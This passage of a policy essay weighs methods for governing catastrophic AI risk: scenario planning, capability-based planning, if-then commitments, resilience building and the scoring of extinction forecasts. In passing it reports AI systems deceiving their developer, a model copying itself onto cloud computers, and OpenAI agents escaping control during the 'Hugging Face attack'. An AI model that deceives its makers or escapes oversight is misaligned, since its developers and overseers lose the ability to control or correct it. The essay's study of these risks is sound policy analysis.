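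The scenarios leave out anything the British government might do, so officials can add their own policies and see what would change. The Government Office for Science recommends that officials test a policy in all five scenarios, work backwards from a future they want, or ask what would happen after a shock. In one suggested shock, the safety checks agreed between governments and AI companies fail because nobody can evaluate a general-purpose system for every use.

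Suppose a department planned to rely on AI companies to report dangerous models. This might work in Transformation Economy, where two American companies dominate the market. It would work much less well in Open Frontier, where many developers build models and anyone can download a powerful one. In Take-Off, it could fail because the most dangerous system had deceived the company that made it. The department might keep the reporting rule but add independent inspections and better defences against attacks, without deciding which scenario was most likely.

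The Government Office for Science gives no likelihoods for its scenarios. It treats estimating them as outside the project's scope and argues that more data or calculation cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty. Officials therefore cannot ignore the Take-Off scenario because somebody has given it a 5% chance. But this approach gives little help to a finance minister who has to decide how to divide a budget between retraining workers and preparing for loss of control.

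The scenarios are also of limited use for testing a policy against the risk of extinction. Only Take-Off mentions a possible existential threat from an AI system, in a short section on what might follow by 2040. A minister preparing for the danger Coxon warns about at the end of this decade would need a harsher scenario.

### Working out what a government must be able to do

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), Mengesha, Collins and colleagues object that the British scenarios describe possible worlds without specifying what a government would have to do in them. They recommend capability-based planning, which armed forces and emergency agencies already use. Planners list what a government may need to be able to do in a crisis, and give priority to the capabilities that would help in many different crises.

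They use Covid-19 to show what can go wrong when planners concentrate on the most likely threat. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but its preparations did not allow for a disease that people could spread without symptoms.

One AI example is an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Officials can ask who would notice if this happened today, which agency would take charge, and whether it could legally order the cloud company to shut the computers down. Even without knowing how likely an escape is, they could discover that nobody has the necessary power.

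The proposed method covers four types of crisis: loss of control, a seizure of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each type, planners choose three features that each have two possible values, such as whether the harm is intended, and look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. They then rate every government capability in every scenario on whether officials could use it in time, whether anything else could replace it, how well it would work and what harm it might do to others. Ministers can apply different decision rules to the same ratings. A cautious minister might choose the capabilities that are essential in the worst scenarios, and another might prefer those that help in the most scenarios.

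Mengesha and colleagues tested 13 of the 65 capabilities on their list this way. Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under almost every rule. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis. Mobilising institutions could do that in 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use could do it in 32%.

If a larger study found the same agreement between rules, a government could begin preparing before its ministers had agreed on how cautious to be. This pilot is too small to establish that agreement. The researchers did the ratings themselves, with at most two for each capability, and they put little weight on the ranking.

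### Combining stories with insurance estimates

A government can test its policies only against futures that somebody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes widening the range of futures by having some people write detailed stories about AI catastrophes and others estimate the risk the way insurance underwriters do.

Their inspiration is an exercise for America's terrorism insurance programme. Insurers had to imagine a car bomb exploding at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023. The instructions specified the weight of the explosive, the amount of radioactive caesium in the car and the direction of the wind. Nobody has carried out such an attack, but each insurer had to estimate its losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

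For AI, an agency would write a similarly precise account of a catastrophe, including the points where someone could have prevented it. Underwriters would estimate its probability and the damage it would cause, and revise their estimates as real events occurred. The agency would combine and publish the results, then start again with a new story. Carpenter and colleagues think the writers and the underwriters should work independently.

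They expect detailed scenarios to reduce both complacency and panic. People often assume that the worst disaster on record is the worst that can happen, and a good story can show them otherwise. A frightening idea may also look less likely once somebody has written down every step.

The underwriters would probably estimate damage more accurately than probability. In the Atlanta exercise, insurers had to estimate only their losses, and they had records of the buildings and businesses they covered. They have no similar records for calculating the chance that an AI system will escape human control. A precise story will also almost certainly not come true in every detail, so the underwriters would have to agree on how wide a range of similar events it represents. The method therefore seems better suited to an AI-assisted attack on a city or a power grid than to human extinction, where past losses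 are little help even in estimating the damage.

### Acting in stages

If a government cannot find one policy that works in every future, it can plan to change its policy later. Robust decision making allows for this in its last step, and some planners make it the centre of their approach.

One version is called adaptive pathways. Planners draw up several sequences of measures, work out when each measure would stop being enough, and note which others would still be available then. *The Use of Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty in the IPCC* (Lempert, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) traces how the United Nations climate panel has used such methods. Bloom developed an example for the Colorado River in which managers would find an extra 2.1 million acre-feet of water a year by 2030, through new supplies or lower demand. If the evidence by then pointed to a severe decline in the river, they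 would raise this to more than 3.6 million over the following decade.

The early measures must not rule out the later ones. A government unsure whether it will ever need to halt AI development could begin by requiring the owners of large data centres to register their chips. Regulators could use the register to enforce ordinary safeguards, and they would struggle to enforce a halt without it.

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a set action if a stated warning sign appears. Holden Karnofsky made an influential case for such promises in 2024. His main example was an AI model that could advise a terrorist on chemical or biological weapons as well as a human expert could. If a model reached that level, its developer would have to stop using it or protect it well enough to prevent misuse. People who disagreed about when a model would reach that level could still agree on the promise,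 and someone who thought it would never happen could expect the promise to require nothing.

Several leading AI companies have adopted commitments of this type, and some governments now require companies to publish safety frameworks. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protections for its new model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for help with such weapons.

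But Mengesha and colleagues point out that companies set quite different thresholds, and that outsiders have no reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed one. They add that commercial pressure tends to defeat voluntary restraint. A company is most likely to regret its promise when the warning sign appears, because a competitor may be about to overtake it. The commitments would be stronger if governments could check whether the sign had appeared and enforce the promised response, and officials would need to know beforehand which of them had the authority to act. Even then, the commitments would work only if the sign appeared early enough.

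In a 1974 paper about building on natural land, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why waiting can be valuable when a choice is irreversible. Suppose a government is considering flooding a valley for a hydroelectric dam. There is an even chance that demand for electricity will grow, in which case the dam is worth £100 million. If it doesn't, the government loses £60 million, because it has destroyed the valley for little benefit. The expected value of building now is £20 million.

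If the government waits a year, it will learn whether demand is growing and can build only if it is. Suppose the delay reduces the dam's value to £90 million. The expected value of waiting is then half of that, or £45 million, which is £25 million more than the value of building at once. Economists call this difference an option value. Even a government that is not averse to risk would benefit from it, because the calculation uses ordinary expected values.

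Publishing the weights of a powerful AI model is also irreversible, because nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded. A developer that first spends six months testing the model can still publish it. The argument also supports waiting before building superintelligence, if people could not undo the result.

However, waiting has option value only if the government will learn something useful. If it knew no more about demand after a year and built the dam anyway, the expected value would fall to £15 million. Amodei's view that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk is therefore a better argument for delay than uncertainty alone. Governments that pause AI development should be able to say what they hope to learn and by when.

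### Hidden judgements of likelihood

The most common objection to all these methods is that nobody can choose a set of futures without judging how likely they are. The British team gave no probabilities for its five scenarios, but it had already discarded some combinations as implausible. The scenarios also do not include an alien invasion, presumably because everyone involved thought it too unlikely to consider.

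Departments make further judgements when they use the scenarios. The Department of Health and Social Care tested its plans against only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, reasoning that advanced AI would exist and that the important question was how Britain would use it. This may be right, but by leaving out both scenarios in which progress slows, the department in effect treated them as too unlikely to matter. A health service that trained fewer doctors because it expected capable AI would have too few if Slow Burn came true.

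The choice of scenarios can also reflect current worries. Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of the 15 planning scenarios used by FEMA, America's emergency agency, concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities. Their own scenarios lean towards disaster because they preferred the more severe scenario when several fitted the same combination of features.

Counting the futures in which a policy succeeds can also introduce probabilities. Suppose an analyst splits the harmless future in the minister's table into ten versions that differ only in which industries benefit, and leaves the other two futures whole. If a policy passes whenever it is within 1 point of the best score, unrestricted development passes in ten of the twelve futures, while safeguards and the halt pass in one each. The analyst has in effect treated a harmless outcome as ten times as likely as a catastrophe.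 Keynes raised the same objection to the principle of indifference.

Some analysts use probabilities openly for part of the problem. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) builds 100 models of the climate and the economy from the published literature. Within each model, it uses probabilities to average over the uncertain numbers. It assigns no probabilities to the models themselves, and chooses the policy with the smallest maximum regret across all of them. This leads to faster cuts in emissions, so a robust policy is not necessarily a mild one.

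Defenders of robust methods can accept most of this. The judgement only has to be rough. Planners who include an implausible future may waste some effort, but they can still decide later that protecting against it would cost too much. Leaving out a plausible future is more serious. Mengesha and colleagues try to prevent this by fixing the features of their scenarios in advance, so that critics can see which combinations are missing. The Colorado planners reduced the problem by generating thousands of futures instead of choosing a handful.

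Analysts can also bring in probabilities at the end, as Bloom did. The thresholds in the minister's table serve the same purpose, and people who favour using probabilities would want to know them too. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether officials should estimate the probability before or after they examine the policies. For AI there is a good case for waiting until afterwards, because the estimates vary widely and many of them lead to the same choice.

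### When no policy is robust

Sometimes every policy fails badly in at least one future. Suppose an international agreement made a halt harder to evade, raising the halt's score in a catastrophe from −35 to −20. Safeguards would still score −40, but their regret in that future would grow from 5 points to 20. The halt's largest regret would stay at 10, so it would become the minimax regret choice. No policy would stay within a regret limit of 5 points in all three futures.

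A single invented number has reversed the recommendation, and critics can fairly object to that. But a halt should be more attractive if it is easier to enforce, and analysts can tell the minister exactly where the recommendation changes. Minimax regret favours the halt when its score in a catastrophe is above −30. The minister can then ask inspectors and intelligence agencies how many developers would be likely to evade a halt, because they have more relevant experience with that question than anyone has with human extinction.

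Analysts would also look for a better policy, such as requiring safeguards now and preparing to halt development if a warning sign appears. Suppose the preparations lower the score by 1 point, so that this policy scores 7 if the technology is harmless and 1 if it does recoverable damage. In a catastrophe it scores −25, slightly worse than an immediate halt, because the halt starts later. Its regrets are 3, 1 and 5, so it passes in every future and has the smallest maximum regret.

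This solution depends on a timely warning. Without one, the policy would score −41 in a catastrophe, 21 points worse than an immediate halt. By expected value, the preparations would be worth making only if the chance of a catastrophe with a timely warning were above about 6%. If the chance of catastrophe were 10%, the warning would have to come in time in more than 62% of catastrophes.

Extinction creates a further difficulty, because a robust policy only has to do acceptably in most futures. A water plan that fails in 1% of simulated futures may still be good, since people can ration water or bring it in from elsewhere. But human survival in 99% of the futures on the analysts' list isn't enough to make an AI policy robust. Ministers can set a minimum that a policy must meet in every plausible future, but a high minimum, like a high cut-off under Peterson's rule, may leave them with no options.

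## The case for acting only on evidence and building resilience

A government has to give people reasons for the policy it adopts, even when no policy works in every future. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue from this duty that a guess about extinction is not a good enough reason to restrict AI. In their view, governments should instead make society better at withstanding and recovering from harm.

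### Reasons the public can examine

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument on the liberal democratic principle that governments should not restrict people because of disputed beliefs that a reasonable person could reject. Officials have to explain the burdens they impose, especially when those burdens are heavy and fall much more on some people than on others. If a government stopped developers from publishing the weights of AI models, for example, it would have to tell everyone who benefits from free models why they should give them up.

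Protection against asteroids would pass this test. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, from which they can estimate how often large ones happen, and data from nuclear tests helps them estimate how large an impact would have to be to ruin the world's harvests. A government could publish the whole calculation for sceptics to check. It could not do this for a 10% estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe from AI because, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, such figures are based on neither past cases nor a reliable theory.

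Officials may also misread p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because hers was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor consider 15% about a thousand times too high to count as optimism.

They think governments should not restrict AI development on the basis of p(doom), though they do not object to companies acting on such forecasts. They still want governments to adopt policies that suit a range of estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible".

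This is a strong argument against a minister whose only justification for a restriction is a p(doom) estimate. But a minister could justify the restriction without p(doom). MIRI has published its premises, and METR has published its findings on the Hugging Face attack, so anyone can examine both. Reasonable people reject MIRI's premises, but they also disagree about wars and interest rates, and governments still have to decide.

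### When an intervention is extraordinary

Kapoor and Narayanan gave a more detailed test in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in May 2026. They were responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thought AI dangerous enough to justify extraordinary regulation. They think an intervention needs a stronger justification if it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking through emergency powers or executive orders.

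The Sanders and Casar bill to ban superintelligence would be extraordinary in the first two ways but not the third, because Congress would have to pass it. Kapoor and Narayanan rank voluntary testing of models before release low on the scale and call export controls on chips a modest intervention.

Advocates of this approach worry that restrictions will keep growing. In the 1990s the American government controlled exports of encryption software, proposed guaranteeing itself a way to read private messages, and began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. But the advocates also give an example of people accepting more government power, when the FBI expanded its surveillance after the invention of dynamite led to a wave of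 terrorism.

Kapoor and Narayanan object on practical grounds to nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous technology out of most people's hands. Nuclear nonproliferation has taken inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though governments could control enriched uranium. They see nothing comparable to control in AI, because the main techniques are well known and rivals can match the best models within months. Scher and colleagues would reply that inspectors can count advanced chips, though their proposal also needs a ban on some research.

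Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access to advanced AI (nonproliferation) may help for a short time. They fear that a government will rely on it and neglect other defences, leaving society unprepared if a single breakthrough makes training cheaper and creates many new dangers at once. In slides for a World Bank conference, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan argues that nonproliferation makes such shocks more sudden.

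### What resilience consists of

Kapoor and Narayanan take cybersecurity as their model. In the early years of the internet, malicious programs spread through networks and did billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, improving browsers and operating systems, testing software automatically and fixing problems faster. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Programs that find flaws at a scale no human could match have been free for years, but they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have fuller access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the change was painful and that AI could give attackers the advantage again.

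Most of the measures below come from their May 2026 essay, and the last two come from Narayanan's slides.

| Measure | What it protects against |
|---|---|
| AI-assisted security tests for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses | Cyberattacks on organisations with weak defences |
| Rewards for finding flaws in more than tech companies' products | Attackers finding the flaws first |
| Screening of synthetic biology orders and tracking of dangerous materials | Terrorists making biological weapons with advice from AI |
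| Attempts by trusted experts to make dangerous compounds using AI | Gaps in the screening and tracking |
| Early warning systems and rapid sharing of information | Attacks that spread before other targets can prepare |
| Transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers | Companies missing or hiding dangerous behaviour |
| A free press and fair labour markets | Concentration of power and wealth |
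| Training for workers | Loss of jobs to automation |

The case for these measures does not depend on a high p(doom). Someone who learns how to make a biological weapon, whether from AI or a textbook, still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so screening could stop them.

A government also needs to know how resilient its country already is. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, 2025) proposes using indicators to assess this, since tests of an AI model alone are a poor guide to the harm it will do in society. A model that can find flaws in hospital software is more dangerous in a country whose hospitals rarely install updates.

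Governments have done little to build resilience. AI is becoming essential to American critical infrastructure faster than anyone can safeguard against the risks, according to *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026). Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* argues more broadly that people have detailed plans for building more capable AI and aligning it but rarely discuss how to prepare society.

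Kapoor and Narayanan's explanation for this neglect also counts against their proposal. Resilience requires lawmakers to provide money, agencies to cooperate and thousands of organisations to improve their defences, and they think the American government is bad at all of this. Restricting a few companies is easier, because a president can do it alone. They conclude that governments should get better at ordinary policymaking. But if a government doesn't improve, a minister who rejected restrictions in favour of resilience could end up with neither.

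Politicians who care little about extinction might still fund resilience out of national self-interest. RAND argues that a country's gains from AI will depend partly on how much it loses to accidents, misuse and disruption, so managing these risks may become critical to national success.

### From normal technology to the missing quadrant

Narayanan and Kapoor published the fullest statement of their outlook, *AI as Normal Technology*, in April 2025. Their "normal" technologies include ones as important as electricity and the internet. They expected AI to transform the economy over decades, because people would first have to turn its abilities into useful products and organisations would then have to change how they work. They thought people could keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and considered superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent. They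 argued that if AI was normal, drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters worse. They made resilience their main approach to catastrophic risks and treated reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* clarified these views in September 2025. It added that resilience should also deal with more diffuse harms, at a time when some people's relationships with chatbots were already causing concern. It argued that researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, which would not lead to superintelligence anyway because many limits on AI's power lie outside the technology. It acknowledged in a footnote that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI did learn to improve itself.

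The guide also claims that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. That claim soon looked doubtful, because OpenAI was still testing the agents that carried out the Hugging Face attack and had not deployed them to customers. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) responded at length in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, offering what they called a middle ground between cybersecurity experts and AI safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers saw such incidents as a crisis for alignment.

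In November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan joined Rishi Bommasani in founding STABL, a nonprofit research organisation. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, explain its outlook with a chart that sorts people by whether they take seriously AI's power to transform society, and whether they take seriously the human and organisational obstacles that slow its effects. Many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's fiercest critics see the power but overlook the obstacles. People who defend existing institutions often do the reverse. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves among those who take both seriously, a group they consider small.

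In medicine, for example, some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly every disease quickly, and others answer that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues think the second group is right about the obstacle but should also ask how to make trials faster.

The November essay is less of a reversal than its language suggests. Its description of AI as transformative fits the 2025 essay's comparison of AI with electricity, and Kapoor and colleagues still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. The biggest change is that they now take recursive self-improvement seriously, which the 2025 essay barely mentioned. They plan to measure progress towards it to give society early warning of its effects. They remain doubtful that AI agents can yet do open-ended research, because in their first tests expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that agents wrote.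 But Amodei had already reported that companies were using AI to build the next generation of AI, so these tests do not rule out faster progress.

They also became less satisfied with society's defences. In 2025 Narayanan wrote in his slides that there was work to do on catastrophic risks "but we're on track". The November essay calls for dramatic institutional change and describes resilience as the most neglected defence. The guide had argued that people could control AI without aligning it, but the new essay includes alignment in a broad set of defences.

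### Whether uncertainty is reassuring

In 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander gave the name "safe uncertainty fallacy" to the argument that AI will be fine because nobody can predict how it will turn out. He imagines astronomers spotting a vast alien starship approaching Earth. People would have reason to worry even though nobody could calculate the odds of an attack.

Narayanan and Kapoor mostly avoid the fallacy because they argue about what justifies a restriction, not about what will happen. But they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is a forecast about an unprecedented event. By their own standard, it needs better support than a guess. A reader made this objection in a comment on the 2024 essay and added that policies should also help if the risk is high.

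They give several reasons why forecasters might overestimate the risk, but do not discuss why forecasters might underestimate it. They defend this by arguing that people who use high estimates to demand restrictions have to justify those estimates. This is reasonable in a debate about whether to restrict AI, but it would be a poor way to prepare a country for emergencies, because planners need to know about errors in both directions.

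The commenter's test also distinguishes between measures grouped under "resilience". Screening synthetic biology orders helps whether the risk of extinction is low or high. People disagree more about making powerful AI widely available. Narayanan and Kapoor favour it because it gives defenders good tools and prevents a few companies or governments from holding all the power. But if MIRI is right, wide availability would also increase the number of developers who could make a fatal mistake.

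### Evidence that companies hold

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demanding strong evidence before regulating can favour the companies that hold it. For decades, tobacco companies called for more research while playing down what their own scientists knew about smoking. AI companies also decide who can study their unreleased models and which test results to publish. Evidence about new dangers also tends to arrive late, because researchers find it easier to study harms that they can measure and that have happened before.

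OpenAI took about two months to begin admitting that its agents were escaping its control. A government that relied on published evidence would have seen no reason to act during that time, even though the evidence existed.

Casper and colleagues recommend that governments make rules that produce evidence, rather than regulate on a hunch. For example, companies would have to register models, report incidents and let outsiders assess the risks. Narayanan and Kapoor support similar measures. They expect a very different future from the AI Futures Project, whose *AI 2027* scenario describes a rapid advance to superintelligence, but in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), both sides supported transparency and auditing.

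Such rules do restrict companies before anyone has proved harm, so they are precautionary by Kapoor and Narayanan's own test. They are easier to justify than a ban because they cost much less and everyone can use the results. People who want to act only on evidence have particular reason to support them, because without them a company could avoid regulation by withholding evidence.

### A disaster with no recovery

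Resilience seems useless against extinction, because nobody would be left to recover. Suppose a package of resilience measures helps only with recoverable damage, raising that score in the minister's table from −10 to 0, and takes half a point off the score in every future. Adding it to unrestricted development raises the expected value by about 0.4 points at any p(doom), so the minister should prefer resilience to doing nothing. But this doesn't show that resilience is enough, because the original safeguards have a higher expected value than unrestricted development with resilience if the chance of catastrophe is above about 1.9%.

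Kapoor and Narayanan can reply that resilience also means withstanding attacks, so it could prevent a catastrophe. Irving thinks an AI would need to hack computers and persuade people to kill everyone. Secure power grids and well-screened laboratories would make this harder, and defenders would have advanced AI too. Resilience would then improve the score in a catastrophe in the minister's table, or make a catastrophe less likely.

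How far this reply succeeds depends on how capable AI becomes. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin improving itself and become so capable that Narayanan and Kapoor's assumptions about its limits no longer apply. If so, AI might find weaknesses that no human defender had considered. A government could gather evidence on this by letting the best available AI attack its defences in controlled exercises. If the defences kept holding as the AI improved, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor.

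People can also support resilience for the opposite reason, that AI is abnormal. The LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology* accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right on those grounds. It argues that if attackers are rapidly becoming more capable, slowing down the defenders would be a mistake.

### Who should have to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, while the Wingspread version of the precautionary principle puts it on people who propose a risky activity. Governments already use both rules. A drug company has to show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it, but a publisher does not have to show that a book is harmless.

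The argument from legitimacy can support either rule. A company that builds superintelligence may be risking the lives of people who never agreed to it, and those people can also ask for a justification. The belief that we will be able to control superintelligence is also disputed, and a reasonable person could reject it. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a state uses force when it bans research, while the company does not. However, one of the state's main purposes is to protect people from serious risks that others impose on them.

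It makes sense to assign the burden of proof according to who can produce the evidence and how much society would lose under the rule. OpenAI knew far more about its agents than any regulator did, so a government could fairly require the company to show how it would contain them before running another test. To justify a ban lasting decades, the government would have to provide much more, including evidence that the danger is real, that milder safeguards would fail and that other countries would not keep developing the technology.

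In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist and Khan write that the evidence points to rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but that it is less clear how much this would speed up AI development or what severe risks it would bring. They still favour some preparation, partly because the possible consequences are so serious.

The division is hardest to apply to a system that nobody can safely test. The developer cannot prove that it is safe and the government cannot prove that it is dangerous, so whoever has the burden of proof loses. A parliament that assigns the burden therefore in effect chooses the policy. It could make that choice easier to correct by passing a ban that expires after two years unless renewed. Narayanan and Kapoor would want new evidence before any renewal, while MIRI would say that two years without incident from weaker systems proved very little.

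## Whether forecasts of unprecedented events carry information

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose government restrictions on AI that are based on p(doom) estimates, partly because they think nobody can tell a good estimate of extinction risk from a bad one. Officials can check that claim without first settling who has the burden of proof. A forecast carries information if the forecaster would probably have given a different number if the danger were different. A thermometer stuck at 20°C fails this test even when 20°C is correct, because it would show the same number at any other temperature.

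### Three ways to justify a probability

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe three ways a forecaster can try to persuade a sceptic. One is to count past cases. An insurer predicts a driver's accidents from the records of similar drivers, and choosing a different group of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. The choice of comparison matters more in politics. Tetlock notes that forecasters could have compared a Greek exit from the euro to failed negotiations, countries leaving international agreements or forced changes of currency. People have compared human extinction from AI to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these comparisons helps to estimate whether developers will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

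A forecaster can also deduce a probability from a theory. In a Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds, because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Some forecasters predict when AI will match people by assuming it will need about as much computation as a human brain, but that assumption has no bearing on whether people could control AI.

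Estimates for asteroids are better grounded because astronomers can combine the two methods. Counting is much less reliable when human behaviour is involved. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal applies counting to terrorism, using a study of more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years. Deaths per attack follow a clear statistical pattern. Extending that pattern to the whole human population gives a chance of about three in a billion that a terrorist attack will cause extinction in the next 50 years.

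titotal advises readers not to take that figure very seriously. The pattern holds over three factors of ten, and the calculation assumes that it holds over seven more. If the line on the graph curved down slightly, the answer could be a thousand times lower. AI has caused too few deaths for anyone to find even this sort of pattern, and deaths caused by today's models might be a poor guide to what later ones could do.

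The remaining option is to rely on the forecaster's judgement. People often have good reasons that they struggle to explain, so officials might sensibly trust someone with an excellent record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even an excellent record would not be a reason to trust a forecast of extinction.

### Scoring forecasts of rare events

Their argument depends on how forecasts are scored. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 70% forecast of an event that happens scores (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09, and lower scores are better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. For the same forecast it is ln 0.7, or about −0.36, and scores closer to zero are better.

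Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who somehow know the true probability of every event they are asked about. These probabilities range evenly from 0 to 100%. F always reports the true probability. G does too, but never goes below 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. G therefore greatly exaggerates the rarest dangers, but this barely affects G's score:

1. The two forecasters differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, which make up 1% of the questions.
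2. On those questions, F's logarithmic score is better by about 0.0025 on average. Spread over all the questions, that is an advantage of 0.000025.
3. Luck typically moves the score on a single question by about 0.3, since unlikely events sometimes happen.
4. Averaging over *N* questions divides the effect of luck by the square root of *N*. Reducing 0.3 to 0.000025 takes more than a hundred million questions.

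Under the Brier score, F's average advantage is only about 0.0000003, so detecting it would take about a trillion questions. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates very unlikely dangers.

That conclusion is too strong, because the calculation assumes that F and G answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, chance would affect both scores in mostly the same way, and about 100,000 questions would give F a 95% chance of outscoring G. If all the questions concerned events with a true probability below 1%, about a thousand would be enough under either scoring rule. Few people would have the patience to answer a thousand such questions, but AI forecasters could do so easily.

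A tournament like this could show who handles small probabilities well in general, but the results might be of little use in judging forecasts about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a forecaster with a superb record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Most people would ignore the prediction, because skill at predicting elections is no reason to expect skill at predicting aliens. This part of their argument does not depend on the number of questions.

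They also point out that the logarithmic score severely penalizes the opposite error, with an infinite penalty for a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens. They think this encourages unsure forecasters to report the higher end of their range. Strictly, the rule rewards reporting the average. If someone thinks 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% are equally plausible, the average is about 2.8%, which is higher than three of the four. But a minister would also need this average to calculate an expected value.

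A good forecasting record can also be falsely reassuring. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, considers a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. It would take 50 years on average to arrive, and until then people who put the chance at about zero would have a better record than people who correctly put it at 2%. Even the catastrophe would hardly correct this under the Brier score, where lower is better. If it came in the fiftieth year, someone who had said 2% every year would have a total of 0.98, and someone who had said zero would have 1.00.

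### The 2022 tournament

The most thorough attempt to get good estimates despite these problems was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran it from June to October 2022, with Tetlock among the organisers. About half of the 169 participants were experts on dangers such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. The rest were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on questions that were later settled. Participants worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and could win money for persuading others. Because forecasts about 2100 could not be checked in time to pay the winners, the organisers also rewarded people for correctly predicting what other participants would say, a method called reciprocal scoring.

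The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Extinction included any outcome that left fewer than 5,000 people alive. The experts also disagreed among themselves, with a quarter giving at least 12% and another quarter giving 0.25% or less. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Narayanan and Kapoor looked through the written reasons for the forecasts and found speculation that anyone might offer. In one scenario, AI accidentally wiped out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

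The choice of participants probably affected the results. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which many people worry about extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts also dropped out before the end. Narayanan and Kapoor think such selection inflates the estimates, but selection can also lower them. Sempere belongs to Samotsvety, a forecasting group that expects more technological change from AI than the superforecasters in the tournament did.

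An experiment with the public gives a stronger reason to doubt such forecasts. The institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, and the median answer was 5%. It then surveyed people from the same sample again, giving them examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asking them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median answer fell to 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million. Answers that change by a factor of more than half a million when the question is asked differently provide almost no information about the danger. Experts who have already thought about the subject are probably less affected by such changes, but the tournament did not test this.

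Participants agreed more about what to do than about the odds. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among dangers, both groups gave AI the largest share. Some of their disagreement was about whether very powerful AI would arrive at all. When superforecasters assumed it would exist by 2070, their median estimate of extinction from AI rose more than fourfold, to about 1%.

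### One word for different disasters

Later surveys have produced figures from well below 1% to more than 20%, largely because their questions differ. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts, superforecasters and the public about AI every month through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a group of 339 experts that includes computer scientists and economists. In May and June 2026, the institute asked how likely AI was to cause a global catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of the world's population (over 800 million people) within a five-year period. The median expert's answers were 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

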